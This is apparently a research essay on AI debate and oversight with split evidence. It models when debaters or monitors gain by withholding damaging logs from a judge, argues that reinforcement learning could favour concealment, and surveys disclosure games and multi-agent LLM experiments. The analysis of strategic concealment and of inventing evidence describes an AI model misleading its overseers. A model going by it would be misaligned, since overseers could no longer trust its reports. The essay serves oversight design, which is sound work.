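| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If Bob knows the port was open, showing the record would make the judge certain of a breach. He does better to withhold it, even from a sceptical judge, unless the judge is sure he has it. A developer who controls which logs each debater can read could tell the judge that Bob has access, which would bring h close to 1. But a debater with access to a long log may still have missed the line that matters, so some doubt usually remains.

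Because the two facts are complements, Bob has more reason to hide the open port after Alice shows the password record. Revealing the port would raise an unsuspecting judge's belief from 25% to 50% before she shows the record, and from 50% to 100% afterwards.

### When neither debater knows which side its record helps

Exclusive-or evidence creates a different problem. Suppose Alice has the morning record and argues that the safety switch ended up in the wrong position, while Bob has the afternoon record and argues that it ended up in the right one. Each debater's score is the final probability the judge assigns to their answer. If both stay silent, the judge still assigns each answer a probability of 1/2, so each debater scores 1/2.

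If Alice shows her record first, Bob can combine it with his own and work out the answer. Half the time the switch's position favors Bob, so he shows the afternoon record and Alice earns nothing. The other half of the time he keeps quiet, and a judge who infers nothing from his silence stays at 1/2. Alice's average reward therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Bob would lose just as much by going first, so both wait, and the debate can end with neither record disclosed.

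Scepticism helps less here than in the breach example. If the judge knows that Bob has the afternoon record, the judge can infer from his silence after Alice's disclosure that the switch is in the wrong position. Alice's average then returns to 1/2, but she earns the same by saying nothing, so she gains nothing by speaking. The judge also cannot learn anything from her initial silence, because a morning flip is neither good nor bad news for her until someone reveals what happened in the afternoon. Silence on both sides therefore remains an equilibrium even with a perfectly sceptical judge.

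Unravelling requires some finding that its holder would want to show, and such findings exist when flipping and not flipping are not equally likely. If the agent has a 10% chance of flipping the switch each time, a morning flip raises the probability of the wrong position from 18% to 90%, so Alice would want to show it. Bob would want to show that there was no afternoon flip. A judge who knows that both have their records can then interpret either one's silence.

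### What a debater can gain against a careful judge

A judge who interprets silence correctly cannot be misled on average. Suppose again that Alice has shown the password record and that Bob has the port record with probability 80%. In 40% of cases he shows that the port is closed, and the judge's belief falls to zero. In the other 60% he is silent, and the belief rises to 83%. The judge's average belief is 50%, the same as if Bob always showed the record when he had it.

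As in Bayesian persuasion, this holds for any disclosure rule that the judge knows. If the reward is linear in the judge's belief, so that each percentage point is worth the same, a debater who has not yet seen any evidence cannot expect to gain from a policy of withholding. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use the same fact to show that a sender's average payoff in their model depends only on how often it incurs the disclosure cost.

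Bob's gains and losses from concealment cancel out on average. When he has a record of an open port, which happens 40% of the time, he gains 0.17 by concealing it. When he has no record, which happens 20% of the time, he loses 0.33 because the judge suspects he is hiding one.

But Bob decides whether to speak after he has read the record. Once he knows that the port was open, silence earns him 0.17 and disclosure nothing. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for what it did with the evidence it saw, and many methods compare several attempts at the same case. Such training would favour silence when Bob has something to hide, even though this policy gains him nothing overall. This is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental finding.

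Withholding can also shift the judge's average belief in the withholder's favor, for example when the judge under-reacts to silence. With the unsuspecting judge in the table, Bob's 80% chance of having the record lowers the average belief in a breach from 50% to 30%.

Concealing evidence can also help a debater when the reward depends on a win-or-lose verdict. Suppose the judge rules that there was a breach only when its probability exceeds 90%. If Bob always shows what he has, he loses in the 40% of cases where he has a record of an open port. If he conceals that record, the judge's probability of a breach never exceeds 83%, so Bob wins every time even though the judge reasons correctly. With a threshold of 60%, the same policy would hurt Bob, because he would lose whenever he stayed silent. He would win 40% of cases by concealing and 60% by being open.

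A logarithmic reward for debaters, like the one that Michael and colleagues used, also gives them a reason to stay silent. It penalises a fall in the judge's belief in a debater's side more than it rewards an equal rise, so a debater prefers an undecided judge to a gamble with the same average belief. With the even-odds switch record, each debater loses 1 bit if the judge stays at 50%. If full disclosure takes the judge to 99% for whichever side is right, each debater loses 3.3 bits on average, so before seeing any evidence, both would prefer the judge to learn nothing.

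Forcing debaters to reveal everything they find can discourage them from looking for evidence. In *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012), a sender who must reveal whatever it finds has no incentive to search, because it cannot expect the results to move the judge's belief in its favour. If the sender can conceal evidence, it searches more when concealment is easier. The judge then becomes more suspicious of silence, and in equilibrium, making concealment easier can lead the sender to reveal more evidence. This matters more for a debater that has to search a million lines of code than for a monitor that automatically receives a log.

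### Whether an opponent brings out more evidence

The usual case for debate is that competition exposes what a single expert would hide. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) compares what competing senders reveal with what they would reveal if they colluded to maximise their total payoff. In the model, the senders simultaneously choose how much to reveal. They have no private information when they choose, and revealing more does not itself reduce their payoffs. Competition can never reveal less than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender, acting alone, could add to any set of disclosures by the others to produce any more informative set that the whole group could produce.

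If each sender can add any missing information alone, competition cannot reveal less than collusion would. Suppose it did. At least one sender must prefer the collusive result, since otherwise the group would not have chosen it. That sender would add the missing information, so the competitive result would not be an equilibrium.

Splitting the evidence between debaters violates the condition, which fails if any party holds even one informative item that nobody else can reveal or reproduce. For example, if Alice has shown the password record, she cannot also show the port record, because only Bob has it.

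Gentzkow and Kamenica show what can then go wrong, using an example of two drug companies that can each reveal only whether their own drug is highly effective. Each drug has a 20% chance of being so. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if they think it more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers on average. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each could also publish trials of the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

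Even parties with the same aims can fail to disclose complementary facts. In another of their examples, two facts determine the truth. Everyone would most like the public to know both, but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each firm can reveal just one fact, silence is an equilibrium, because a firm that speaks alone leaves the public knowing only one fact, the outcome everyone likes least. If any firm can reveal both, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

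The theorem does not apply directly to a debate with a verdict reward, because the debaters' total reward is fixed and there is no best joint outcome to compare with. Its reasoning still carries over. If each debater could disclose all the evidence alone, neither would accept less than it would earn under full disclosure, and neither could earn more, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither debater has this protection when the evidence is split. Under the 90% threshold, Alice wins 40% of cases if Bob shows his port record and none if he conceals it, so she would show it herself if she had it.

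Gentzkow and Kamenica add that taking turns can prevent disclosure even when their condition holds. A sender may withhold information it would like to reveal because it expects the others to respond with something worse. Alice has the same reason to withhold her half of the switch record.

### Whether one debater's openness encourages the other's

Kartik and colleagues ask how a second sender affects the first when each may or may not have evidence. Each sender wants to move the judge's belief up or down, and their reward is linear in that belief. If neither disclosing nor concealing evidence carries a penalty, the second sender does not change what the first discloses, but the judge still benefits from hearing both.

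This changes if concealment is costly, perhaps because an audit might expose it. A sender on the verge of concealing bad news knows that silence would leave the judge with a more favourable belief than the evidence warrants. But it expects the other sender's evidence to move the judge towards the truth on average, which makes concealment less attractive. Each sender therefore discloses more when the other discloses more.

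If disclosure is costly, for instance because each item needs legal review, the effect reverses. A sender on the verge of disclosing good news knows that if it stays silent, the judge will view its case less favorably than the evidence warrants. But it expects the other sender's evidence to correct part of that error, so it has less reason to disclose. This happens even when the two senders want opposite verdicts. The same could happen in a debate if disclosing evidence uses up scarce words or turns.

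In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, this makes adding an opposed sender slightly harmful, though it was supposed to help. The judge picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth. A single sender has evidence 80% of the time, and disclosing it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36. This sender shows both of the findings that favour its side, and the judge's average loss is 0.1864. With a second, opposed sender, each shows only its most favourable finding, and the loss rises to 0.19. Raising the deduction for disclosure to 0.38 can bring the loss back down to 0.1864.

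Kartik and colleagues call two senders' disclosures strategic complements when each encourages the other, and strategic substitutes when each discourages the other. The terms describe the senders' decisions rather than the evidence. Their main results assume that the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and such evidence is substitutable under the log rule.

Neither effect appears in the breach example. If Alice and Bob decide simultaneously, the judge's belief in a breach is the probability that the agent had the password times the probability that the port was open. If the judge interprets silence correctly, the second probability averages 50% however much Bob discloses. Alice therefore gains the same amount on average from showing the password whether Bob is open or secretive, and any disadvantage of disclosing or concealing affects her choice equally in both cases. This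 calculation covers one pair of facts, and the result may differ for other complementary evidence.

They also examine senders who might hold the same evidence. Without costs, two senders on the same side each disclose more than they would alone, but two opposed senders each disclose less. When both opposed senders are silent, the judge has to consider that Bob may be hiding something that would have helped Alice. This makes the judge less suspicious of Alice, so she can conceal more. Overlapping access therefore does not guarantee disclosure if the judge cannot tell who has seen what. Feature debate avoids this problem because both debaters are certain to have all the evidence.

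Uncertainty about the opponent's evidence also limits judges who can commit to a rule. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when debaters cannot see each other's available arguments, a judge can guarantee an error bound inversely proportional to the right side's advantage, and they construct a case in which no rule can improve on this rate. For example, the bound halves if that side has ten times as many arguments as its opponent instead of five times as many. When debaters know each other's available arguments, the error can shrink much faster.

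Opposed parties may also search less for evidence. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) argue that when experts' rewards are linear in the judge's belief, their decisions to acquire evidence are strategic substitutes, meaning each expert has less incentive to investigate when the other investigates more.

### How sceptical people are of silence

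Unravelling depends on judges drawing the right conclusion from silence, and people do so only partly. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 422 people play 45 rounds of a disclosure game. In each round, a sender saw a random number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so in theory senders should withhold only a 1.

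Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but a 2 only 43% of the time. When receivers got no feedback, they guessed an average of 2.16 after a silence, while the true average was about 1.69. Senders therefore lost little or nothing by hiding a 2. The receivers' average guess was roughly two-thirds of the way from 3, the average of all the numbers, to the correct figure. If a judge under-reacted to the same degree in the breach example, with an 80% chance that Bob has the record, Bob's silence would raise the judge's belief in a breach to 71% instead of 83%, and the judge's average belief would fall from 50% to 43%.

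Experience helped only when receivers learned the true number after every round. With this feedback, they guessed 1.43 on average in the last five rounds when the sender stayed silent, close to the true average of 1.33. Without it, their guesses stayed around 2 to 2.2 for most of the game, even as the hidden numbers got lower. Telling participants late in the game how often senders had reported each number did not produce unravelling.

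The same people alternated between the two roles and often concealed low numbers as senders, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain their mistakes as receivers. Doubt that human senders would act in their own interest does not fully explain them either, because receivers' guesses fell by only about 0.2 when they faced a computer programmed to do so. Feedback barely changed receivers' stated beliefs about senders. They seem to have learned to guess lower after seeing their mistakes, without revising their view of why senders stay quiet.

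In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that how much senders concealed depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and that these expectations were accurate on average. A debater trained against a credulous judge could likewise learn to exploit that credulity. Human judges of difficult AI debates would also rarely get the kind of feedback that worked, because nobody may ever find out what a debater hid.

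The experiment was also an easy test of scepticism, because receivers knew for certain that the sender had a number and which way the sender wanted to push the guess. A judge of the breach debate has to estimate whether Bob has a record and then combine what his silence implies with what Alice has shown.

In a laboratory test by Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders who reported publicly in turn revealed more information in total than a single sender. However, the test was of Bayesian persuasion, where senders commit in advance, so it provides little evidence about whether people would volunteer a damaging record that only they possess.

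### Tests with language models

Research on language models has studied parts of this problem separately. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey. They gave the models the evidence in three rounds and varied its order. When the models had no instructions on how to update, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with a Bayesian estimate, and the smaller models were less consistent. But the court eventually saw all the evidence in every trial, so the models never had to consider why a side had left something out. A model could do well on this test and still, like the judge in the table, fail to suspect that evidence was being withheld.

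*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) comes closer, with a benchmark of how models treat missing support for a claim. It compares their default answers with those they give after reading an explicit rule, reasoning step by step, or checking their own work. A sceptical judge needs to be good at weighing missing support, since a missing record means more when the available evidence ought to be complete. To interpret a debater's silence, the judge must also consider what the debater stood to gain from it.

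*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) provides some evidence on whether models withhold information when they have a motive. Models played buyers with private information in supply-chain negotiations. High-type buyers had an incentive to pass as low types, because a seller who recognised them could demand more. Low types disclosed truthfully 52.1% of the time and high types 48.2%. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but much smaller than unravelling would produce. High types also withheld information slightly more often (47.8% against 46.5%), but this difference was not significant. Some buyers sent deceptive signals about their type, which debaters with verifiable records could not do.

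Debate experiments rarely split the evidence between debaters, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) doesn't either. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge does not have. Splitting the evidence would offer the judge plenty of such information, but it would also let each debater hide its share.

In a direct test, researchers could give each debater one of two complementary records and tell only some of the judges which debater has which record. They could then compare the judges' beliefs after a debater stays silent with 1/(2 − h), and check whether debaters trained on a verdict reward learn to withhold more from the judges who weren't told.

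## Critics and overseers who each see part of the record

Unlike debaters, the file monitor and the network monitor have no answer to defend. Whether they share their logs depends on how the developer rewards them and on whether either recognises that someone else needs the information it has.

### Paying a critic to change the judge's mind

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a variant of debate with one predictor and one critic. The predictor forecasts what a human judge will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. The critic then writes an argument meant to move that forecast as far as possible, and the predictor updates. They repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final belief and the critic for how far its argument moved the forecast. After training, the developer keeps the predictor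 and discards the critic.

This critic is in much the same position as Alice in the Alice–Bob–Alice game, because its reward depends on where the forecast stood before it contributed. Unlike that game, market making rewards movement in either direction, whether or not the forecast gets closer to the truth. No one needs to know the correct answer to calculate the reward, but the critic can get more reward by releasing its evidence in small pieces.

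Suppose the critic has readings from three detectors that are each right 80% of the time, and they read high, low and high. If it presents all three at once, the forecast rises from 50% to 80% and the critic earns 30 points. If it presents them one at a time, the forecast rises to 80%, falls back to 50% and rises to 80% again, which earns 90 points. Under pay per improvement, the ups and downs would cancel, so the critic would earn 0.68 bits either way if there was a breach. Hubinger notes that Katja Grace earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes the buyer's mind, and that Paul Christiano judged her scheme untenable because the liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces.

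Hubinger's critic works alone, so it cannot wait for another critic to speak first. If two critics each had part of the evidence, the order in which they spoke would also matter. The table shows how far each would move the predictor's forecast on average, assuming that both disclose their full records and the predictor always forecasts the correct probability.

| Evidence | First to report | Second to report |
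|---|---|---|
| Password and open port | 25 points | 25 points |
| Two 80% detectors | 30 points | 19 points |
| File log and network log | 0 points | 2 points |
| Two halves of the switch record | 0 points | 50 points |

The two monitors would still prefer to report second, as they do when they are paid per improvement under the log rule. In the breach case, that rule pays more for reporting second, but paying for movement makes the two positions equally good.

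### Critics that look only one step ahead

Hubinger would prevent slow disclosure by making the critic myopic, so that it optimizes only the reward for its current argument. It should then present all at once everything that moves the forecast in its chosen direction. He expects this kind of myopia to be easier to verify than the kind debate needs, where a debater may plan ahead within a debate but not across debates. An overseer would only have to detect whether the critic plans ahead at all, not how far. He suggests that the predictor could help a human check for this, but the proposal includes no experiment.

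Myopia does remove the motive to wait in the breach case. Under pay per improvement, Alice expects to earn something by reporting at once, whatever she has found, and she earns nothing now by staying silent. If she ignores what she could earn later, reporting at once is her better option.

Myopia does not help with the two monitors. The file log by itself leaves the forecast at 1%, so a myopic file monitor has no reason to quote it. Myopia can also make matters worse. A forward-looking Alice has a reason to give a weak hint about her half of the switch record, because the hint can draw out Bob's half and she then profits on her next turn. A myopic Alice has no reason to give the hint, because the hint itself earns her nothing.

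A myopic critic may also leave out evidence that points the other way. With the same three readings, it would present the two high ones first, raising the forecast from 50% to 94%. On its next turn it would earn more by presenting the low one, which lowers the forecast to 80%. The judge therefore gets all the evidence if the exchange continues until the forecast settles, but not if a fixed limit stops it after one argument.

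Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version of market making with language models. They used prompts instead of training, and the same model played both predictor and critic. The predictor gave a judgment and a probability, and the critic tried to shift that probability, repeating this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the predictor had given ten judgments. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. The GPT and Llama models gained at most 5 points, and on one set of ethics questions they lost about a point. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the critic, since the comparison is with each model's first answer.

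Both roles had the same knowledge, and Gho and colleagues assumed that both took part in good faith, so the experiment did not test withholding. Their stopping rule would be risky with split evidence. If neither half of the switch record changes the forecast on its own, three 50% forecasts in a row would count as a settled answer.

### Crediting reports with hindsight

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making from forecasts to other decisions. Copies of the same model take turns giving information to a human evaluator. After each contribution, the developer records what the evaluator would now decide. Once no copy has anything worth adding, the evaluator estimates the value of each change in decision, using everything they have heard. Each copy earns the value of the change it caused, minus the cost of its information.

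Judging contributions in hindsight, by the evaluator's final belief, fixes the earlier case of the seller who leaves out the context that weakens a claim. The claim loses 0.07 bits and the context earns 0.13. A later copy therefore has a reason to supply the context, and the first copy has a reason not to make the misleading claim without it.

They prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others say nothing. Among such statements, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the evaluator, which isn't always the best information available. In their counterexample, one piece of information points to the right decision, a second refutes it at low cost, and a third refutes the second but has a cost of 100. The first copy withholds the first piece because defending it would cost too much. For a monitor, the third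 piece might be a proof that an innocent explanation is false, which the evaluator would need days to check.

The proof assumes that every copy has the same information. When the evidence is split, the file log alone changes neither the forecast nor the decision, so the file monitor gets no credit for quoting it, even in hindsight, once it is clear from the network log why the file size mattered. The network monitor gets all the credit. If quoting the file log has any downside for the file monitor, the monitor does better to withhold it.

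Splitting the evidence also weakens the scheme's protection against collusion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a fixed group of copies could cooperate to raise its total reward, and they rely on the possibility that another copy will join and expose the group. But a new copy that cannot read either log would not have the evidence to do this.

### Rewarding the answer that settles the question

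A developer could instead give a prize to whichever report finally convinces the judge. Jain, Chen and Parkes (2009) analysed this rule in *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums*, using a forum model based on Yahoo! Answers. In the model, the asker's secret threshold for closing the question is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the value of all the information. If several users answered in the last round before closing, one of them, chosen at random, wins the prize.

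With complements, the only equilibrium without randomised strategies is for everyone to wait until the final round. With substitutes, everyone posts in the first.

The breach example shows where the incentive to withhold evidence comes from. If value is measured in bits, either fact alone is worth 0.311 of the 0.811 bits that both are worth together, or 38%. If Alice and Bob both report in the first round, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If Alice waits while Bob reports, his report settles the question 38% of the time, and she wins the other 62%. Bob faces the same odds, so both wait.

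Jain and colleagues also considered dividing the prize in proportion to the value each round's answers added. If Alice waits under this rule, she still has a 62% chance of being able to answer, but she then gets only 62% of the prize. She therefore averages 38%, compared with 50% if she reports immediately alongside Bob. With two reporters, immediate reporting is an equilibrium whenever one record alone is worth at least 29% of the pair. The password and the port meet this threshold. The file log and the network log do not, because each is worth nothing alone, and neither do the two halves of the switch record.

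Splitting the prize according to added value resembles paying per improvement, the rule that makes Alice wait in the breach case. With the split prize, she reports early because the question might close before she answers, and she would then earn nothing.

The third rule gives equal prizes to the most recent k answers. With enough winners, early posting becomes an equilibrium for complements. For example, if each of ten pieces is worth twice as much as the one before, six answers must win. But everyone posting together in any other round is also an equilibrium, so the group could still settle on the last. This rule can't help a panel of two, because rewarding more than one answer would give both monitors a prize regardless of timing.

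These results depend on a stylised forum in which all pieces are interchangeable and users care only about points. Some evidence suggests that real askers favour late answers. Jain and colleagues cite a study of the South Korean forum Naver Knowledge-iN, where askers can choose several best answers. Askers in its C++ section chose the last answer 69% of the time and the next-to-last 51% of the time.

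### Paying overseers to match the final report

All the methods based on real outcomes require someone to find out eventually whether the agent stole the file. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last reporter's forecast. Reporters each speak once, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every report there is a small chance that the market ends. If the forecast before a report was q₀, the report changed it to q, and the final forecast is r, the reporter earns

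r · log₂ (q/q₀) + (1 − r) · log₂ [(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

The last few reporters get a flat fee.

Paying people to agree with a colleague normally gives them two reasons to misreport. If the colleague will see their report, they can try to push the colleague towards a more extreme belief that matches it. If the colleague won't see it, they can do better by staying close to the initial forecast, since the colleague may have learned nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both motives weaken as the final reporter gains more evidence that the earlier reporter lacks. The final forecast then becomes a good proxy for the truth, and no single earlier report can influence it much.

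For detectors that are each right 80% of the time, the theorem guarantees that honesty is the best policy if at least six more detectors will report before the market ends. It assumes that everyone else is honest and that the readings are independent given the truth, which makes them substitutes under the log rule. Universal silence is also an equilibrium, but detectors earn nothing in it, while they expect to earn something when all report honestly.

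The file monitor earns nothing even if it is honest. Its log leaves the forecast at 1%, so q equals q₀ and the payment is zero whatever the final forecast is.

The network monitor has the opposite problem, because its reward can be large but depends on whether others believe it. Suppose the file monitor has quoted the archive's size, the network monitor finds a match and raises the forecast to 91%, and nobody who reports later can read either log. If they trust the network monitor and leave the forecast at 91%, it earns 5.6 bits, but it would earn the same by inventing the match. If they distrust it and return the forecast to 1%, it loses 3.4 bits even though it told the truth. Ten more monitors would not help unless some had their own evidence about the theft.

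Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with trusted reporters could place them at the end. For the two monitors, that would mean ending with a reviewer who can read both logs, at least in a sample of cases. They have not tested the market on people or models, and they leave to future work the case where evidence isn't independent given the truth.

### Giving every overseer the same reward

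A shared reward removes the motive to hide a log from a judge who uses evidence well. But reading a log takes effort, and a monitor may prefer to leave the reading to its colleague. If each monitor's reward is the full gain in bits minus the effort of its own reading, we can work out when this would happen from the values already calculated for the examples.

Suppose reading a detector is worth the effort only if it yields more than 0.2 bits. The first reading yields 0.278 bits and the second only 0.182, so one monitor reads and the other relies on it. With complements, the danger is that neither reads. Suppose checking for the password or the port must yield more than 0.35 bits to be worth the effort. Alice gains 0.5 bits from checking if Bob checks too, but only 0.311 if he doesn't, so there is one equilibrium where both check and another where neither does. For the switch record, mutual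 neglect is an equilibrium if reading takes any effort at all, since half the record is worthless.

Dividing the reward makes this worse. If Alice and Bob split the gain equally, Alice earns only 0.25 bits by checking after Bob has. She won't check at a cost of 0.3, even though her check is worth 0.5 bits to the judge.

The file monitor still does better under a team reward than under the other rules. When both logs are reported, a team reward gives both monitors credit for the improvement, while a per-improvement reward goes only to the second to report. But a team reward doesn't separate each monitor's contribution, so the file monitor may need many training cases to learn that quoting the size helps.

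### Why competitors sometimes share ideas

Complementary evidence can also encourage sharing. *Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) models two rivals who exchange ideas honestly, even though each would like to keep an advantage. They share because each can have a new insight only after hearing the other's previous thoughts, so a player who stops sharing also stops receiving new ideas.

Suppose Alice loses an advantage worth 1 if she tells Bob an idea, and Bob has a 60% chance of responding with an improvement worth 2 to her. Her expected gain of 1.2 exceeds her loss, so she tells him. Bob then faces the same choice about his improvement. For this to continue, neither can know which message will be the last. If Bob knew that Alice would never reply, he would keep the improvement to himself, and Alice would have no reason to tell him her idea.

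In Stein's conversation, Bob doesn't have his next idea until Alice speaks, so waiting doesn't help her. In the breach game with the two monitors, Bob already has the port record and will report it on his only turn whatever Alice does, so she can wait for it without losing anything.

Some oversight tasks may be closer to Stein's model. A network monitor with millions of entries might notice the suspicious upload only after the file monitor gives it a time and file size to look for. But the file monitor benefits only if it gets something useful in return, such as another address to check in its own log. If the first match is enough to decide the case, the network monitor has no further reason to cooperate, and it gets the reward if monitors are rewarded for each improvement.

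Macrosynergy's *Why fund managers share trade ideas* describes an experiment in which players acted as hedge fund managers and could exchange investment ideas. Even rivals with no personal connection shared ideas because they expected feedback. In Stein's model of a longer chain, however, where A talks to B and B then talks to C, undeveloped ideas can travel far, but more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups. A judge at the end of such a chain might therefore hear many early suspicions but few fully developed arguments.

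### Groups that fail to share without a motive

People often fail to combine their evidence even when they all want the right answer. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the facts that only one member knows would point to the right one if combined. A 2012 meta-analysis, which Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Consilience*, found that groups spent much more time on common information than on unique information and chose the right option less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

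*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All four know that West City is reached by a bridge and has hotels ready, and that East Town is reached by a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. None of these four facts rules out a destination alone, but the first two together rule out West City and the last two rule out East Town, so the right choice is North Hill.

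Li and colleagues tested 15 models on these tasks, with ten sessions per task. Groups whose members each had only part of the information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start.

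The low scores came from agents not mentioning facts rather than misunderstanding them. When Li and colleagues automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the agents to share helped much less. On the three tasks also given to people, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when told that members had different information and 46.7% when told to share everything. Single agents with all the facts reached 73.3%.

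Larger groups benefited less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven, although these figures rest on only seven and five tasks, respectively. Longer discussions did not reliably help either, as GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20. Telling one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

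HiddenBench is deliberately difficult, since Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents usually failed it with partial information and usually solved it with full information. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more. The results still matter for oversight because the agents had no competing rewards and nothing to gain from silence. They did not know that their information differed, so an agent could easily assume that a fact only it had was irrelevant or already known to everyone. The file monitor could make the same mistake about a routine file access.

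A monitor that withholds evidence while it waits for a better reward looks the same to the judge as one that doesn't know its evidence is valuable. To distinguish the two causes, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change the incentives. Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera did this with people in 2009, giving three-person groups a hidden profile under either cooperative or competitive conditions. Competitors withheld more of the information that only they had, but not significantly more of the information everyone had. They also made worse decisions, because they were reluctant to abandon their first preferences rather than because they shared less.

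Li and colleagues varied how cooperative or combative their agents were. Groups told to be very combative never reached a correct majority. But those instructions changed the style of discussion, not what an agent stood to gain, so we can learn little from them about strategic withholding by models.

### Asking the right overseer to speak

When agents have no motive to withhold, a better-organised discussion can recover most of the missing evidence. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two facts relevant to the decision and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed.

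In Consilience, the method of Babu and colleagues, a controller measures after each message how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the message added anything new, and whether the group seems to be agreeing too early. It then chooses one of four steps. It can ask the agent who disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or clarify a disagreement, or it can ask the agent who has spoken least to offer new evidence or join the discussion.

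Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. It also averaged 13 points more than agents who had all the information but did not discuss it. This is possible because a model given every fact at once can still overlook one. The best controller used fixed thresholds and did better than a trained network or a language model in the same role. When Babu and colleagues removed each step in turn, accuracy fell most when they removed the step that brings in quieter agents.

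Asking for more evidence is a sensible response when evidence is complementary. The river's height doesn't rule out any destination by itself, so the controller may score that message as uninformative. A low score makes the controller ask for further evidence, which could reveal the fact about the dam. A judge who took the same low score to mean there was nothing left to learn would stop too soon.

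Consilience also includes a limited statistical guarantee. Before each step, the system tries the alternatives on copies of the discussion and compares the results. It then ensures, with a chosen probability, that the selected step is not much worse than the best alternative by the controller's own measure of how well the discussion is going. The guarantee does not cover whether the group will reach the right answer.

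The agents in these experiments were not rewarded for withholding evidence when they answered the controller's requests. A monitor rewarded for each improvement could answer a request for new evidence with a true but unimportant detail and save the rest for its last turn. Automatic disclosure would prevent this because the monitor would not choose what to share. But it is practical only when the facts fit into a message, and developers use monitors partly because the full logs are too long for the judge to read.

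## Payment and timing rules that bring disclosure forward

A developer who cannot make the monitors hand over their logs automatically can still change how much the monitors gain by waiting. In the breach game, Alice delays under pay per improvement because she earns 0.311 bits for her password record if she reports it before Bob reports on the port, and 0.5 bits if she reports it afterwards. Several rules shrink or remove that difference. Most of their proofs concern traders in prediction markets, so applying them to AI monitors rests on argument rather than proof. Most of the rules also require someone to find out eventually whether the breach happened.

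### Paying less for late reports

Chen and colleagues, building partly on an earlier paper by two of them, Dimitrov and Sami, proposed a market scoring rule in which every gain or loss shrinks as the market goes on. If each turn's gains and losses are d times the previous turn's, Alice averages 0.311 bits by showing her record on the first turn and 0.5d² bits by saving it for the third. She does better by showing it on the first turn when d is below about 0.79.

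This calculation compares plans that Alice makes before she reads her record. If she decides after reading it, and can withhold the record but not forge it, immediate disclosure is an equilibrium only when d is below about 0.77. In that case, Bob has to guess what her silence means, and she can profit by correcting his guess.

The discount also reduces Bob's reward, even though he had no earlier turn. At d = 0.77 he averages 0.385 bits instead of 0.5, so he won't read the port log if the effort is equivalent to losing 0.4 bits. The discount likewise reduces the reward of a monitor whose evidence only appears late, such as one watching for an upload that hasn't happened yet.

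Discounting does not stop reporters from bluffing if they post forecasts without showing their records. Alice can earn an unlimited amount by correcting a trusting Bob, and a fixed fraction of that amount is still unlimited. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee than honesty. They consider two reporters with independent evidence who alternate forever. In every equilibrium, the average gap, in bits, between the current forecast and the one both records would support shrinks exponentially.

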